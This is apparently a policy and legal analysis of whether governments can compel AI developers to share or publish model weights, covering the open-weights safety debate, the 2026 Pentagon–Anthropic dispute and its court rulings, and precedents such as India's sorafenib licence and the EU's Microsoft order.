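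Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that he had never advocated a ban, but he rejected the claim that open models "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" (Fortune (2026)). He also thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more than defenders, according to SmarterX. He considers open models harder to keep safe because a developer cannot revoke access or update the safeguards after release (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

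Anthropic opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wants to stop companies in "an authoritarian state" from distilling American ones (Just Security). Amodei also asked for tighter chip export controls and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could restrict open models without a ban. If testers first removed a model's safeguards, as an attacker would, a strong open model would fail more often than a closed one.

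The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would go further than Amodei. A heading in his *AI #179 Part 2* reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it also lets anyone publish any model regardless of what the government decides. The logic is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how capable a model must be before the government needs the power to stop its release.

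Defenders of open models reply that text alone does not make a weapon. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists other obstacles to a biological, chemical or nuclear attack, including the need for practical skill, laboratory access and materials, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. These are good reasons to doubt that open models would lead to such attacks, but they offer little reassurance about hacking, which requires little more than a computer. Critics also question the AI laboratories' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies.

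In August the White House left open models out of its voluntary framework for testing advanced AI. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, defended the decision, arguing that users modify open models so quickly that a federal test could be out of date within days.

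Tech Policy Press published the opposite argument, that any reason to check the safeguards of closed models also applies to open ones. It also described the framework as "voluntary in name only", since companies that refuse may face export controls or other measures. The speed with which open models can be modified is a reason to test the modified versions. Government testers had already examined Kimi K3 before its release, but they had no power to delay it.

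Congress has concentrated on promoting open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, would direct the Commerce Department to support the adoption of American open models. Its sponsor introduced it on 27 August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026)), and the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved it by early September. The department would also publicise the risks of models from "foreign adversary" countries and compare their cost, performance and adoption with those of American models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans). As these sources describe it, the bill would not require any company to publish a model.

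The industry was still worried on 2 December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across many sectors (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Competing with China and serving the public

Market share would be the measure of success under the American proposals. Gabe Evans, the sponsor of the House bill, introduced it as an answer to a "Communist China" that is "working every day to outcompete us". Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants safer American open models to be a national priority so that China does not dominate the field. The Manhattan Institute mentions hospitals, but mainly as customers who might otherwise choose Qwen. Measured by market share, the policy would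 succeed if a hospital switched to an American model, even if its patients fared no better.

India has a different reason for wanting open models. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that dependence on a single supplier lets one government "switch off national capability overnight", and that open models end this dependence. A downloaded American model would do that as well as a Chinese one.

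The two aims partly overlap. A health ministry could plan a clinical trial around a predictable release and would benefit from a model that resists hijacking. But a laboratory could meet the institute's conditions with a model that writes excellent software but answers badly in Kinyarwanda. If Congress also wanted the bargain to help public services, it could require each release to include a version small enough to run on a clinic's laptop, with published test results in the languages of the countries expected to use it. That would cost a laboratory much less than opening its best model.

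## The Pentagon and Anthropic: how far an American government can compel a provider

AI laboratories could decline the bargain that the Manhattan Institute proposed. But in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to obtain Anthropic's Claude models on its own terms. The dispute concerned weapons and surveillance, and nobody asked Anthropic to publish its weights. Still, the dispute prompted lawyers to work out what the Act could force an AI developer to do, and much of their reasoning also applies to a government that wants a model for hospitals or schools.

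### What the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the military allowed more than the public one, including offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

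In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

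The Pentagon argued that the armed forces must decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also feared that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk.

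Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon makes a strong point that commanders making real-time decisions cannot wait for a company's approval. But its promise to obey the law does not address Anthropic's objection that the law is out of date. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI. The two sides would then not have to settle such questions in a contract.

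Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. By then the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare, so no court has ruled on whether the threat was lawful.

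### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon based its designation on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a separate court. The law at issue in San Francisco covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. Judge Lin, who heard that case, suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand.

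Much of the evidence came from the government's own conduct. Michael called Anthropic hostile in a memo of 2 March, but two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act also undermined his case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national defence, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

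The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in that case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the judges wrote that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. It also concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unconnected to its public advocacy.

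Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading is more practical than the majority's, under which the Pentagon could treat many of its suppliers as risks, since most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests.

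The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

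Both rulings concern the government's power to stop buying from a company. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and neither ruling would let it force Anthropic to supply anything. The Pentagon lost Claude and did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic. But a government with several good suppliers has little need for compulsion. Rozenshtein reports that other leading developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

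### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950, and it gives the president three powers that could matter for AI. The most familiar is the priority order, which requires a company to fill the government's order before those of other customers. Agencies regularly use it for defence purchases, including software. Applied to an AI company, it would give the government access to the API ahead of other customers.

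The president can also require a company to accept a contract and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way in the Korean War. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, has found that the government has barely used the allocation power since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

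The government's remaining power is to demand information. President Biden relied on it in an October 2023 executive order, and in 2024 developers of the most powerful models had to report to the Commerce Department on their training and safety tests, who held the weights, and how the weights were protected. They did not have to hand over the weights. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans had called even this reporting duty overreach.

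Hegseth's threat probably concerned the power to compel contracts and allocate services. Rozenshtein considers two demands Hegseth could have made. In the milder one, Anthropic would supply the same model without the two restrictions in its usage policy. The government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, and that the law lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could argue that Claude without the restrictions was a product it did not sell to anyone, since the regulations let companies refuse orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

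In the harsher case, the government would make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly say that a company must make one. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers from vague laws. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a New York magistrate judge refused one of its requests. The FBI relied on a weaker law, so the case is only a rough guide. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, wrote that the threat to force a redesign of Claude's safeguards was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

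Because refusing such an order can be a crime, a company that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it immediately. The threat of an order can also be enough if the company would rather agree than spend months in court, but Anthropic did not give in.

Parts of the Defense Production Act may have lapsed, since Congress last extended it through September 2026. In October the administration announced that it would use the Act's funding to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026), but that does not show whether the power to compel companies is still in force.

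### Compensation for a published model

Even a clear law would have to comply with the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data, and it objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and use them when assessing rivals' products.

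The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that disclosure destroys their value because an owner's main right is to keep others out. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years would be a taking. After 1978 companies had legal notice that the agency might disclose their data, so disclosure would not be a taking if Monsanto submitted data anyway in return for permission to sell its products.

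On this reasoning, Anthropic would have a strong claim to compensation if the government published the weights of a model it had already trained, because Anthropic has kept them secret and no law warned it that it would have to release them. A developer would have a weaker claim if Congress announced the duty first and attached it to something valuable, such as public computing power or an antitrust exemption. Congress probably could not avoid paying by making publication a condition of selling AI at all. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court said that selling ordinary goods is not a special government benefit.

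The compensation would be large, because courts measure it by the owner's loss. In the earlier example of a model that cost $500 million to train, publication after six months cost the developer $216 million even with open rivals. A leading model could be worth far more. Anthropic told Lin's court that the Pentagon's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Those measures mainly affected government-related business, while publication would affect all of its sales.

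The Fifth Amendment does not forbid compelled publication. Under *Monsanto*, a company generally has to let the taking go ahead and sue for payment afterwards. This does little to help a developer if the government underestimates the value of its weights, because the developer cannot make them secret again.

### Whether weights are speech

A developer could also object that an order to publish its weights would force it to speak. American courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, as a federal appeals court did with encryption software in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did rather than what it expressed.

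Weights fit this category less well than source code does. The training process sets these billions of numbers automatically, and no programmer can learn an idea by reading them. But developers choose the training material and decide how a model should respond to people, which resembles editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions by websites about what to show users are protected expression. Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how far this protection extends.

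An order to retrain a model probably raises a harder speech question than an order to publish its existing weights, since retraining could make a company build in values it rejects. Publishing the weights would not change the model. The government could compare a publication order to a duty to disclose a product's ingredients, though such duties normally cover a few facts and not the whole product.

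The same argument about speech applies when a government forbids publication. If weights are speech, the Constitution gives some protection both to Meta when it wants to release a model and to Anthropic when it doesn't. A government could more easily defend a ban if it could show that the model helps people carry out cyberattacks, because it could then say it was targeting the model's function, as in the DVD case. It would have no similar argument for forcing a company to publish.

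Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's public statements about AI safety but did not decide whether Claude's weights are speech.

### Four orders

Legal support differs greatly among four kinds of order: to serve the government, to change the terms of use, to hand over the weights in confidence, and to publish them. The assessments in the table assume that the Act's powers are in force. Rozenshtein does not cover the last two orders, so the assessments of those two extend his reasoning.

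| Order | Legal basis under the Act | Main obstacle | Value of a health purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the government | Strong, for an existing product on its usual terms | The need must count as national defence | High in an emergency |
| Change the terms of use | Arguable for contract terms, weak for retraining | The result may be a new product | Some in an emergency |
| Hand over weights in confidence | Uncertain | The developer may not supply weights to anyone | Some in an emergency |
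| Publish the weights | Very weak | No clear authority, large compensation and a speech claim | Little |

The government's case for a confidential copy would depend on whether the developer already supplies copies of its model to customers. Anthropic provides Claude to the Pentagon or a main contractor, which runs it without Anthropic's involvement. An order for another copy on similar terms would look like an order for an existing product. A developer that offers only an API could say that it has never supplied its weights to anyone.

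The power to demand information would be a poor substitute. Officials might use it to obtain the weights for inspection, but running a hospital service on them would go well beyond the power's purpose of informing the government. A compelled transfer could also require compensation, though probably less than publication would.

None of the powers in the Defense Production Act is well suited to ordering a company to publish its model's weights. The priority and allocation powers let the government decide which buyers get a scarce product, but published weights would be available to everyone, including rival armies, which would conflict with the Act's purpose of supporting national defence. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law to compel publication, and the developer could still seek compensation and object on free-speech grounds.

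### Whether a health or education purpose would help

A health emergency would make some of these orders easier to justify. The Act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness, and during the coronavirus pandemic the Trump and Biden administrations used the allocation power for medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. If public health officials needed a particular model to track an outbreak, an order requiring its provider to serve them first would have a good precedent.

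A hospital that wants help writing patients' notes is not facing an emergency, and neither is a school that wants an English tutor, though a president might claim otherwise. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have kept expanding the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. His institute, Cato, opposes most intervention of this kind, but the pattern he describes suggests that the Act's definition restrains presidents less than its wording implies. A company fighting an order could still ask a court to enforce the definition.

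Courts would also defer less to a civilian agency. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A health department could not make that argument about a chatbot for clinics.

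The government would have to compensate the owner even if it acted for a good purpose. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the law was meant to protect public health. Congress could specifically authorise compulsory access to AI for hospitals and schools. This would answer the objection that the Defense Production Act covers only national defence, but the owner would still be entitled to compensation.

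A purchase contract avoids most of these problems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for abandoning a coherent published strategy on intellectual property in AI systems and resorting to threats. A health department would do better to agree on the permitted uses before its staff depend on a model, and to secure the right to keep running the delivered version if its relationship with the provider breaks down.

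### Why open weights remove the provider's veto

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could switch off a weapon in the middle of a war. Lin found that it could not. Once the military has a copy of Claude, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the questions users ask. Anthropic banned autonomous weapons by contract but had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

Anthropic still had three ways to refuse: insisting on contract terms, training the model to decline certain requests, or withholding the next version. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence can't insist on such terms, and users can often remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. The developer can still withhold its next model, but it can't control copies that people already have.

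Public services can benefit from being able to modify a model themselves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. With an open-weight model, the agency's own engineers could have made the change.

The same freedom extends to the uses Anthropic refused to allow. A security service could use a published model to sort through its citizens' messages, and no company would be in a position to object. A restrictive licence would be hard to enforce against a government. Publishing a model would not make it more reliable at controlling weapons either, and the army using it would have to find its faults without the company's help.

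A government can stop its own public services from using a model even if the weights are published. After Trump's order in February, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, suspended access to it. The order covered all use of Anthropic's technology, so officials could have applied it to a downloaded copy too.

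An open-weight model would have solved Hegseth's problem with the supplier's veto more completely than an order under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon could have adapted such a model without anyone's consent, but the armed forces of every other country could have done the same.

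## Compelled access in other industries: a cancer drug and Windows

American law offers little basis for ordering a company to publish its model's weights, but governments elsewhere have forced companies to share other valuable technology. In 2012 India let a local manufacturer copy a patented cancer drug without the owner's consent. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to tell its competitors how Windows communicates with servers. Courts upheld both orders, but neither would be easy to repeat for an AI model. The Indian manufacturer needed only permission, because it could make the drug itself, and Microsoft had too much business in Europe to leave.

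### India's licence for sorafenib

Sorafenib, which the German company Bayer sells as Nexavar, slows advanced kidney and liver cancer. Bayer obtained an Indian patent in March 2008 and charged about ₹280,000 for a month's treatment, or roughly $5,280 according to UNCTAD (2020). In December 2010 Natco, an Indian manufacturer, asked Bayer for a licence to sell the drug for less than ₹10,000 a month, but Bayer refused.

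The judgment in Bombay High Court's *Writ Petition No.1323 of 2013* (2014) explains what Natco could do next. Three years after the grant of a patent, anyone who has tried and failed to get a licence from its owner can ask the Controller of Patents for a compulsory one. The applicant has to prove at least one of three grounds:

1. The patent holder has not met the public's reasonable requirements.
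2. The public cannot buy the invention at a reasonably affordable price.
3. The patent holder has not "worked" the invention in India, meaning put it to commercial use there.

Natco applied in July 2011, and in March 2012 the Controller decided that it had proved all three.

The first ground was the clearest. Bayer's own medical director estimated that 8,842 Indian patients needed the drug, and Bayer supplied about 200 of them in 2011. Bayer wanted the court to count the sales of Cipla, another Indian company, which was selling a copy while Bayer sued it. The judges said that a patent holder could not rely on sales it was trying to stop, and that Cipla's sales were too small anyway. If Cipla's patients each used as many packs as Bayer's, the two companies together reached about 1,800 people, a fifth of those who needed treatment.

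Bayer argued that its price had to cover the cost of its failed drugs as well as the successful one. The High Court said that the patent authorities had no means of investigating what a fair price would be, so they had to compare the prices presented to them. Because Natco was offering the drug for ₹8,800 a month, the judges ruled against Bayer on price. This is a harsh test, since a company that paid for none of the research can always charge less. But Bayer had objected to producing its accounts, and it never disclosed how much of its research cost it had recovered from the American government, which could reimburse up to half.

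Bayer also ran an assistance programme that gave some patients most of their tablets free. The High Court treated this as charity, because patients could not insist on it and Bayer decided who qualified. An AI developer that gives free credits to selected clinics would face the same objection.

The Controller had ruled that an invention is worked in India only if someone manufactures it there. The appeal board and the High Court disagreed, holding that imports can be enough if the patent holder explains why it could not manufacture locally. Bayer had factories in India and gave no explanation.

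The licence capped Natco's price at ₹8,800 for 120 tablets, a month's treatment. Natco had to make the drug in India and give it free to at least 600 needy patients a year, according to BioCentury's *Bayer, Natco cancer, generics news* (2014). It also had to pay Bayer 6% of its net sales. The appeal board raised this to 7%, which would give Bayer ₹616 on a month's treatment sold at the maximum price.

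The board refused Bayer's request to suspend the licence during the appeal, so Natco could sell the drug in the meantime. The Supreme Court ended the case in December 2014 with a two-sentence order, as Managing IP's *India’s Supreme Court declines to hear compulsory licence appeal* reports. That was four years after Natco's first letter, but Natco had its licence after 15 months.

### What patients gained

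The medical charity MSF put the fall in price at 97%, comparing Natco's price with Bayer's. But patients could already buy Cipla's version for about ₹28,000 a month, and Natco's price was 69% lower than that. Within a month of the licence, Cipla cut its price by more than three quarters and undercut Natco by over 20% (Scrip's *Cipla slashes Indian price of generic Nexavar*). By September 2012 Cipla was charging ₹5,400, according to the Intellectual Property Appellate Board's *Order (No. 223 of 2012)* (2012). Competition therefore lowered the price further than the terms of the licence did. The licence also made the supply more secure, since a court could have stopped Cipla's sales at any time.

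More than a year later, cheap copies dominated the Indian market (Scrip's *Generics dominate as Bayer fights on against Indian Nexavar licence*), but market share does not measure how many more people got treatment. Bayer argued that 99% of Indians could not afford even ₹8,000 a month. The benefit to each patient was also modest, because sorafenib improved outcomes by only a few months (Bognar, Bychkovsky and Lopes, 2016, *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*).

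The figures from Thailand are better. In 2008 its government issued compulsory licences for three cancer drugs, including the breast cancer drug letrozole. The cost of a letrozole pill fell from $7.35 to about $0.20. *Policies and Programs to Facilitate Access to Targeted Cancer Therapies in Thailand* estimates that the typical number of patients per half-year rose from 645 before the licence to 3,683 afterwards. That comparison overstates the licence's effect, because use had been growing for years and had already reached 2,232 patients by 2008, and Thailand was expanding its public health coverage at the same time.

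The Thai licences also left the health service dependent on outside suppliers. Their doubts about whether the licences were lawful delayed the cheaper drugs by a year. In late 2010 imports of letrozole from India ran short, and the government had to buy from Novartis, the company whose patent it had overridden.

Sometimes the threat of a licence was enough. Thailand dropped its plan to license another Novartis drug, imatinib, after the company agreed to supply it free to patients in the public system. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a review of earlier studies, found that Brazil obtained lower prices for an HIV drug by threatening to license it. These threats were believable because factories in India could already make the drugs.

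India does not routinely grant such licences. According to Bognar and colleagues, it refused one for dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, on the grounds that nobody had properly sought a voluntary licence first.

### Article 31 of TRIPS

India could override Bayer's patent without breaking its treaty obligations because of Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. The agreement took effect in 1995 and requires members to grant patents on medicines. Article 31 lets a government use a patented invention, or authorise someone else to use it, without the owner's permission. It sets these main conditions:

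- The government must consider each case on its merits.
- The user must first have sought a licence on reasonable commercial terms.
- The licence must be non-exclusive, and limited in scope and duration to its purpose.
- It must mainly supply the domestic market.
- The owner must receive adequate payment and be able to have the decision reviewed.

A government can skip the negotiation in an emergency, or if it wants the invention for public, non-commercial use, which should cover a public hospital. Governments can also grant compulsory licences when there is no emergency. In the 2001 Doha Declaration, WTO members confirmed that each country may choose its own grounds, and India granted its licence for sorafenib on grounds other than an emergency.

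Under the domestic-market condition, compulsory licences were of little help to countries without drug factories, so WTO members later created a procedure for exporting medicines to them. The only well-known use of this procedure was to send HIV medicine from Canada to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009.

Article 31 allows someone to use an invention but does not oblige the owner to hand anything over. That was enough for sorafenib because a patent applicant has to describe the invention publicly in return for the right to keep others from using it for a limited time. Natco could read how to make the drug, so Bayer's patent was the only obstacle.

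### Vaccines: permission without know-how

Covid-19 vaccines were harder to copy than tablets. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic. No other company was able to make the vaccine in large quantities as a result, because a patent does not contain everything a factory needs to know about mixing the ingredients, testing each batch and satisfying a regulator. Afrigen, a South African company in a programme backed by the World Health Organization, copied the vaccine without Moderna's help in early 2022, but only in laboratory quantities. Rich countries had begun using the original more than a year earlier.

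AstraZeneca took the opposite approach and taught the Serum Institute of India to make its vaccine. The institute had produced more than a billion doses by the end of 2021. AstraZeneca's vaccine was easier to manufacture, and the institute was already among the world's largest vaccine makers, so the transfer of know-how explains only part of the difference. In June 2022 WTO members relaxed some patent rules for Covid-19 vaccines but did not require any company to share its know-how.

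A ministry that obtained a model's weights and the software that runs them could have an exact copy working within days, without a factory or years of practice. Permission to use the model without those files is worth even less than Moderna's promise was. Nobody can work out billions of weights from a written description, so the ministry would have to train its own model.

### The Microsoft order

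In the Microsoft case, the owner had to hand over technical information. Around 2000, more than nine in ten personal computers ran Windows. Offices also needed work group servers, the machines that manage logins, shared files and printers. Windows computers communicated with Microsoft's servers using protocols, or communication rules, that the company kept partly secret. In 1998 its competitor Sun Microsystems asked for this information. Microsoft refused, and Sun complained to the European Commission.

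European competition law normally lets even a dominant company choose its customers. In earlier cases about television listings and pharmaceutical sales data, the EU's courts had accepted exceptions if four conditions were met. In September 2007 the Court of First Instance applied them to Microsoft:

1. Competitors could not do business in a neighbouring market without the information. Servers that did not work smoothly with Windows were hard to sell.
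2. Refusing it was likely to eliminate effective competition in that market. The Commission did not have to wait until the last competitor had gone.
3. The refusal kept a new product from consumers. The court accepted a looser version of this condition, that the refusal held back technical development.
4. The company had no objective justification. Microsoft said that sharing would reduce its incentive to innovate, and the court found this too vague.

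The Commission's order, issued in March 2004, gave Microsoft 120 days to provide complete and accurate specifications to competitors on reasonable terms, and required the company to keep the specifications up to date. Competitors would learn what messages Windows sent and accepted, but would not get the source code, the instructions that programmers write. The Commission also fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for bundling its media player with Windows.

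Microsoft then delivered documents that the independent expert overseeing compliance found unusable. It offered to license some source code instead, but reading millions of lines of code is a poor way to learn a protocol. Once the documents improved, the two sides argued about the price. For the secret information alone, Microsoft first wanted 2.98% of a competitor's revenue from the products concerned, or €298,000 a year for a company with €10 million in such sales. In October 2007, a month after losing in court, it accepted a single payment of €10,000.

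| Penalty | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Refusal to share information, and bundling | €497 million |
| July 2006 | Incomplete documentation | €280.5 million |
| February 2008 | Unreasonable royalties until October 2007 | €899 million, cut to €860 million on appeal |

Microsoft paid fines totaling about €1.6 billion and complied three and a half years after the order. Although it could afford the fines, it would have had difficulty giving up the European market.

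The main beneficiary was Samba, a free program that lets computers running Linux do the work of a Windows server. Its developers obtained the documentation in December 2007 and used it for Samba 4, which could manage the logins of a whole Windows network. They released that version in December 2012, almost nine years after the order. Sun had settled with Microsoft in April 2004, and Oracle bought Sun in 2010. The order produced a useful free product, but too late for Sun, the competitor that had asked for it, and a nine-year delay would be very long in AI.

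### Android Auto and access to AI

The EU's top court made some access claims easier in February 2025. Enel X, an Italian company, had an app for finding and booking electric car charging points. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts a phone's apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

Under *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment about newspaper delivery, Enel X would have had to show that it could not do business without Android Auto. It could not have shown this, because drivers could still use its app on their phones. The Court of Justice held that this requirement protects companies that build something for their own use. A dominant company that has built a platform for outside developers may break the law by excluding one of them, even if access would only make the developer's app more attractive. The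 company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. It can also ask for fair payment and a reasonable amount of time to provide access.

For AI models, this distinction probably separates the API from the weights. A developer that sells API access to thousands of software companies has built something for outsiders to use. If a dominant developer cut off a company that makes tools for clinics, the 2025 judgment would help that company. Developers have usually kept the weights for their own use, so a claim for the weights would have to meet the stricter test. The claim would be stronger if the developer had already supplied copies to other customers, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon.

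Either claim also requires the developer to be dominant, and a company in a market with several strong closed models and open ones close behind may not be. Open models therefore make compelled access both less necessary and harder to win in court.

The Commission has begun to apply access rules to AI, but mostly to help AI companies. In December 2025 it began investigating Meta's terms for WhatsApp, which kept out rival AI assistants. In January 2026 it began specifying how Google must let other companies' AI services use the Android features available to its own assistant, Gemini. Both cases concern access to a phone or a messaging service, and neither would give a hospital a copy of a model.

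### What weights have in common with each case

| | Sorafenib | Windows | A closed model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient lacked | Permission | Documentation | The files |
| Where it could be found | In a public patent | Inside Microsoft | On private computers, often abroad |
| What the owner had to do | Nothing | Write it down and keep it current | Deliver a working copy |
| Why the order worked | Natco could make the drug | Microsoft needed the European market | Depends on the owner's business in the country |

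A compulsory licence for sorafenib also cost Bayer little outside India. Marijn Dekkers, then Bayer's chief executive, said, "We did not develop this product for the Indian market, let's be honest" (quoted in *Profits First, Health Second*). More than 80% of the financial gains from cancer drugs come from rich countries, according to Bognar and colleagues, so a licence confined to India did not affect most of Bayer's profits. Bayer did claim that Natco's tablets had turned up in Pakistan and China, but Natco denied selling them there.

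One leaked copy of a model's weights could supply the whole world, whereas a few boxes of smuggled tablets do limited damage. A developer therefore has much more reason than Bayer to resist a licence in a small market, even if the licence pays fairly. The state would have to convince the developer that the weights would not leak.

A drug also stays the same for decades, while a copied model falls behind newer ones and keeps costing money to run. An order that covered later versions would resemble Microsoft's continuing duty to update its documents, and would likewise need years of supervision.

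### Trade secrets and source-code clauses

Article 31 of TRIPS covers patents, but model weights are usually trade secrets, which fall under Article 39. That article requires WTO members to let owners stop others from acquiring or using secret business information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". TRIPS has no detailed procedure for compulsory licences of trade secrets, which some could read to mean that governments cannot grant them. Another reading is that a lawful order from a public authority, for a proper purpose and with payment, is not a dishonest commercial practice.

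The legal scholars Olga Gurgula and John Hull took the second view in a 2021 article on Covid-19 vaccines. They proposed compulsory licences for manufacturing secrets that would require the recipient to keep them confidential. Their proposal would suit a ministry that wants a model for its own hospitals, but it would not support publishing the weights. Few countries have such a law, so a ministry would probably have to ask parliament for one first. In the United States, the government would also face the constitutional limits that came up in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

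Newer trade agreements add another obstacle. Many forbid a government to demand a foreign company's source code, often specifically as a condition of selling its software in the country. The exceptions differ:

| Agreement | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP) | Terms in commercially negotiated contracts. The ban covers mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure |
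| United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) | A regulator or court may demand the code for a specific investigation or case, with safeguards against disclosure |
| European Union and United Kingdom | Orders by courts and competition authorities, and code that a company shares voluntarily, for instance under a public contract |

An order like the one against Microsoft would fit the European exception. The exception in the North American agreement would let a regulator inspect a model's code but not let a hospital use it.

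A trade panel could decide either way on whether weights count as source code, so a cautious ministry should assume that it might lose. In the ordinary sense of the term, weights are not source code, because no programmer writes them. A developer would reply that the clauses exist to stop governments from extracting software companies' most valuable secrets, and that the weights are now the most valuable part. The USMCA also protects an "algorithm expressed in that source code". It defines an algorithm as a set sequence of steps, which fits the program that runs a model better than it fits the weights.

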